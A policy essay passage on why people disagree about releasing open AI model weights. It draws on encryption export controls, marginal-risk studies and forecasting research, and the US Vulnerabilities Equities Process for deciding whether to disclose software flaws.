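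Ruohonen and Kimppa's account of encryption is better evidence for the role of interests, because the measure there was precise. In 1998 Wassenaar members agreed to control "strong" encryption according to the number of bits in its keys, the secret numbers that lock and unlock a message. But the United States and its technology industry still got shorter keys excluded from the controls, and in 2000 the European Union ended controls on encryption exports between its members. The Clinton administration then relaxed its own rules for those countries and several others. Ruohonen and Kimppa attribute the American change to the end of the Cold War, growing demand for technology, deregulation and globalization.

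The two explanations work together. People with a stake in a decision can choose whichever row of the table supports their position, and as long as they say only "the balance", their opponents can't easily question the choice. Requiring people to state their measure makes this harder but doesn't remove their stake. Some positions, such as OpenAI's support for open weights in the July 2026 letter, don't follow from obvious commercial interests. A few cases can't show how much each explanation contributes, so it is safest to ask what someone means before concluding that they are arguing in bad faith.

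### When people agree on the measure

Kapoor and colleagues argue that people disagree about open models because claims about the models' effects are imprecise. One of their examples is a 2023 study by MIT researchers of what open models could tell someone trying to make a biological weapon. The researchers recommended preventing the spread of model weights, but they hadn't checked what people could find on the internet. Later studies by RAND and OpenAI did compare the two, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with the internet alone.

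Adding the baseline turned a vague warning into a question that an experiment could help answer. The results weren't final, because a study can miss a small effect and later models were more capable. The idea of marginal risk was broadly accepted, but the dispute over open weights continued because its supporters still used different baselines. Kapoor and colleagues expected that some "philosophical tensions" would probably never be resolved.

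The Forecasting Research Institute tested this more directly. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. The participants all forecast the same defined outcomes, discussed their reasons and looked for cruxes, which were questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. The study was about human extinction and similar catastrophes, but its method could also apply to hacking.

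The median forecast of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20% among the people who were worried and 0.12% among the skeptics, and neither group moved much toward the other. The researchers expected that learning the answer to one of the questions most likely to bring the groups together would close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point of twenty. The groups had agreed on the question but still disagreed widely about the facts, and the evidence due by 2030 seemed unlikely to resolve that disagreement.

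The gap was much smaller when the question covered a broader range of severe harms over the next thousand years. The skeptics put the probability at 30% and the worried group put it at 40%. Part of the apparent disagreement about whether AI was dangerous was therefore about which harms would happen and when. The discussions clarified what the participants disagreed about but didn't bring them to agreement.

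Before a planned open release of a model, opponents in the cyber debate could forecast intrusions at large companies and small organizations over one year and five years, with and without the release. They could also say which result would change their recommendation. If their forecasts were similar but they still disagreed about the release, they would know to discuss values or the burden of proof. Afterwards, they could check only the forecasts for the option the developer chose.

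### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

When a US agency discovers a zero-day flaw, the government can keep it secret for spying and hacking or report it so that someone can fix it. Agencies with different interests make this decision together through a formal procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how the government decides whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. The agency that found the flaw recommends one or the other, and other agencies have five days to say how either choice would affect their work. If they can't agree, the review board votes. If the board wants the flaw disclosed, the agency that found it has seven business days to report it. The board reconsiders the flaws it keeps secret every year.

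The U.S. government's 2017 charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep a flaw secret. It favors disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. It lists questions about defense, intelligence and police work, commerce and relations with other countries, but has no formula for combining the answers. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who has advised the government, told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists. Even a software maker may not know how many medical devices or banking machines contain its code.

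Annual reconsideration sometimes changes the decision to keep a vulnerability secret. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* says that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten that the board had reviewed in earlier years and decided to keep secret.

But outsiders can't tell from these figures how strongly the process favors defense. The government has said in the past that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews, but it hasn't published the totals. If the 29 new flaws disclosed in 2023 were 90% of those reviewed, the board kept about 3, whereas if they were 50%, it kept 29. The intelligence agencies also don't collect data on how many disclosed flaws were patched, so nobody can use the report to measure the benefit to defenders.

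Agencies can also keep flaws out of the process if they buy them under a nondisclosure agreement or receive them from foreign governments under certain agreements. Between 2010 and 2013, agencies largely failed to follow the process. Because the presumption in favor of disclosure is policy rather than law, a president can change it. Jason Healey of Columbia University told Zero Day he could easily imagine the default changing to keeping flaws secret unless there was a reason to disclose them.

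In the interview with Help Net Security, Jaya Baloo recommends applying the VEP's way of thinking to AI models. She would ask whether a tool's total benefit to defense outweighs its advantage to offense, instead of whether it could help an attacker. This is a better question because it counts both sides. But the answer for the invented release still depends on the period, the discount rate and the weight given to a catastrophe, so a review board for AI models would have to state those choices.

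Such a board would also need a separate argument for any presumption in favor of openness. The VEP can favor disclosure because telling a software maker about a flaw usually helps defenders, even though the government can't take the information back. Publishing a model's weights is just as irreversible, but it gives them to attackers as well as defenders.

AI may make the existing process harder to run. Daniel (2026) argues in *After the Flood* that the process must change because of a coming flood of vulnerabilities found with AI. The 39 disclosures in 2023 were few enough for officials to discuss individually, but Anthropic had reported more than 5,000 open-source flaws to maintainers by November 2026. Keeping flaws secret may also become less useful. If other countries and criminals find the same flaws with similar models, the government would leave its own systems exposed to protect a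 secret that others already know.
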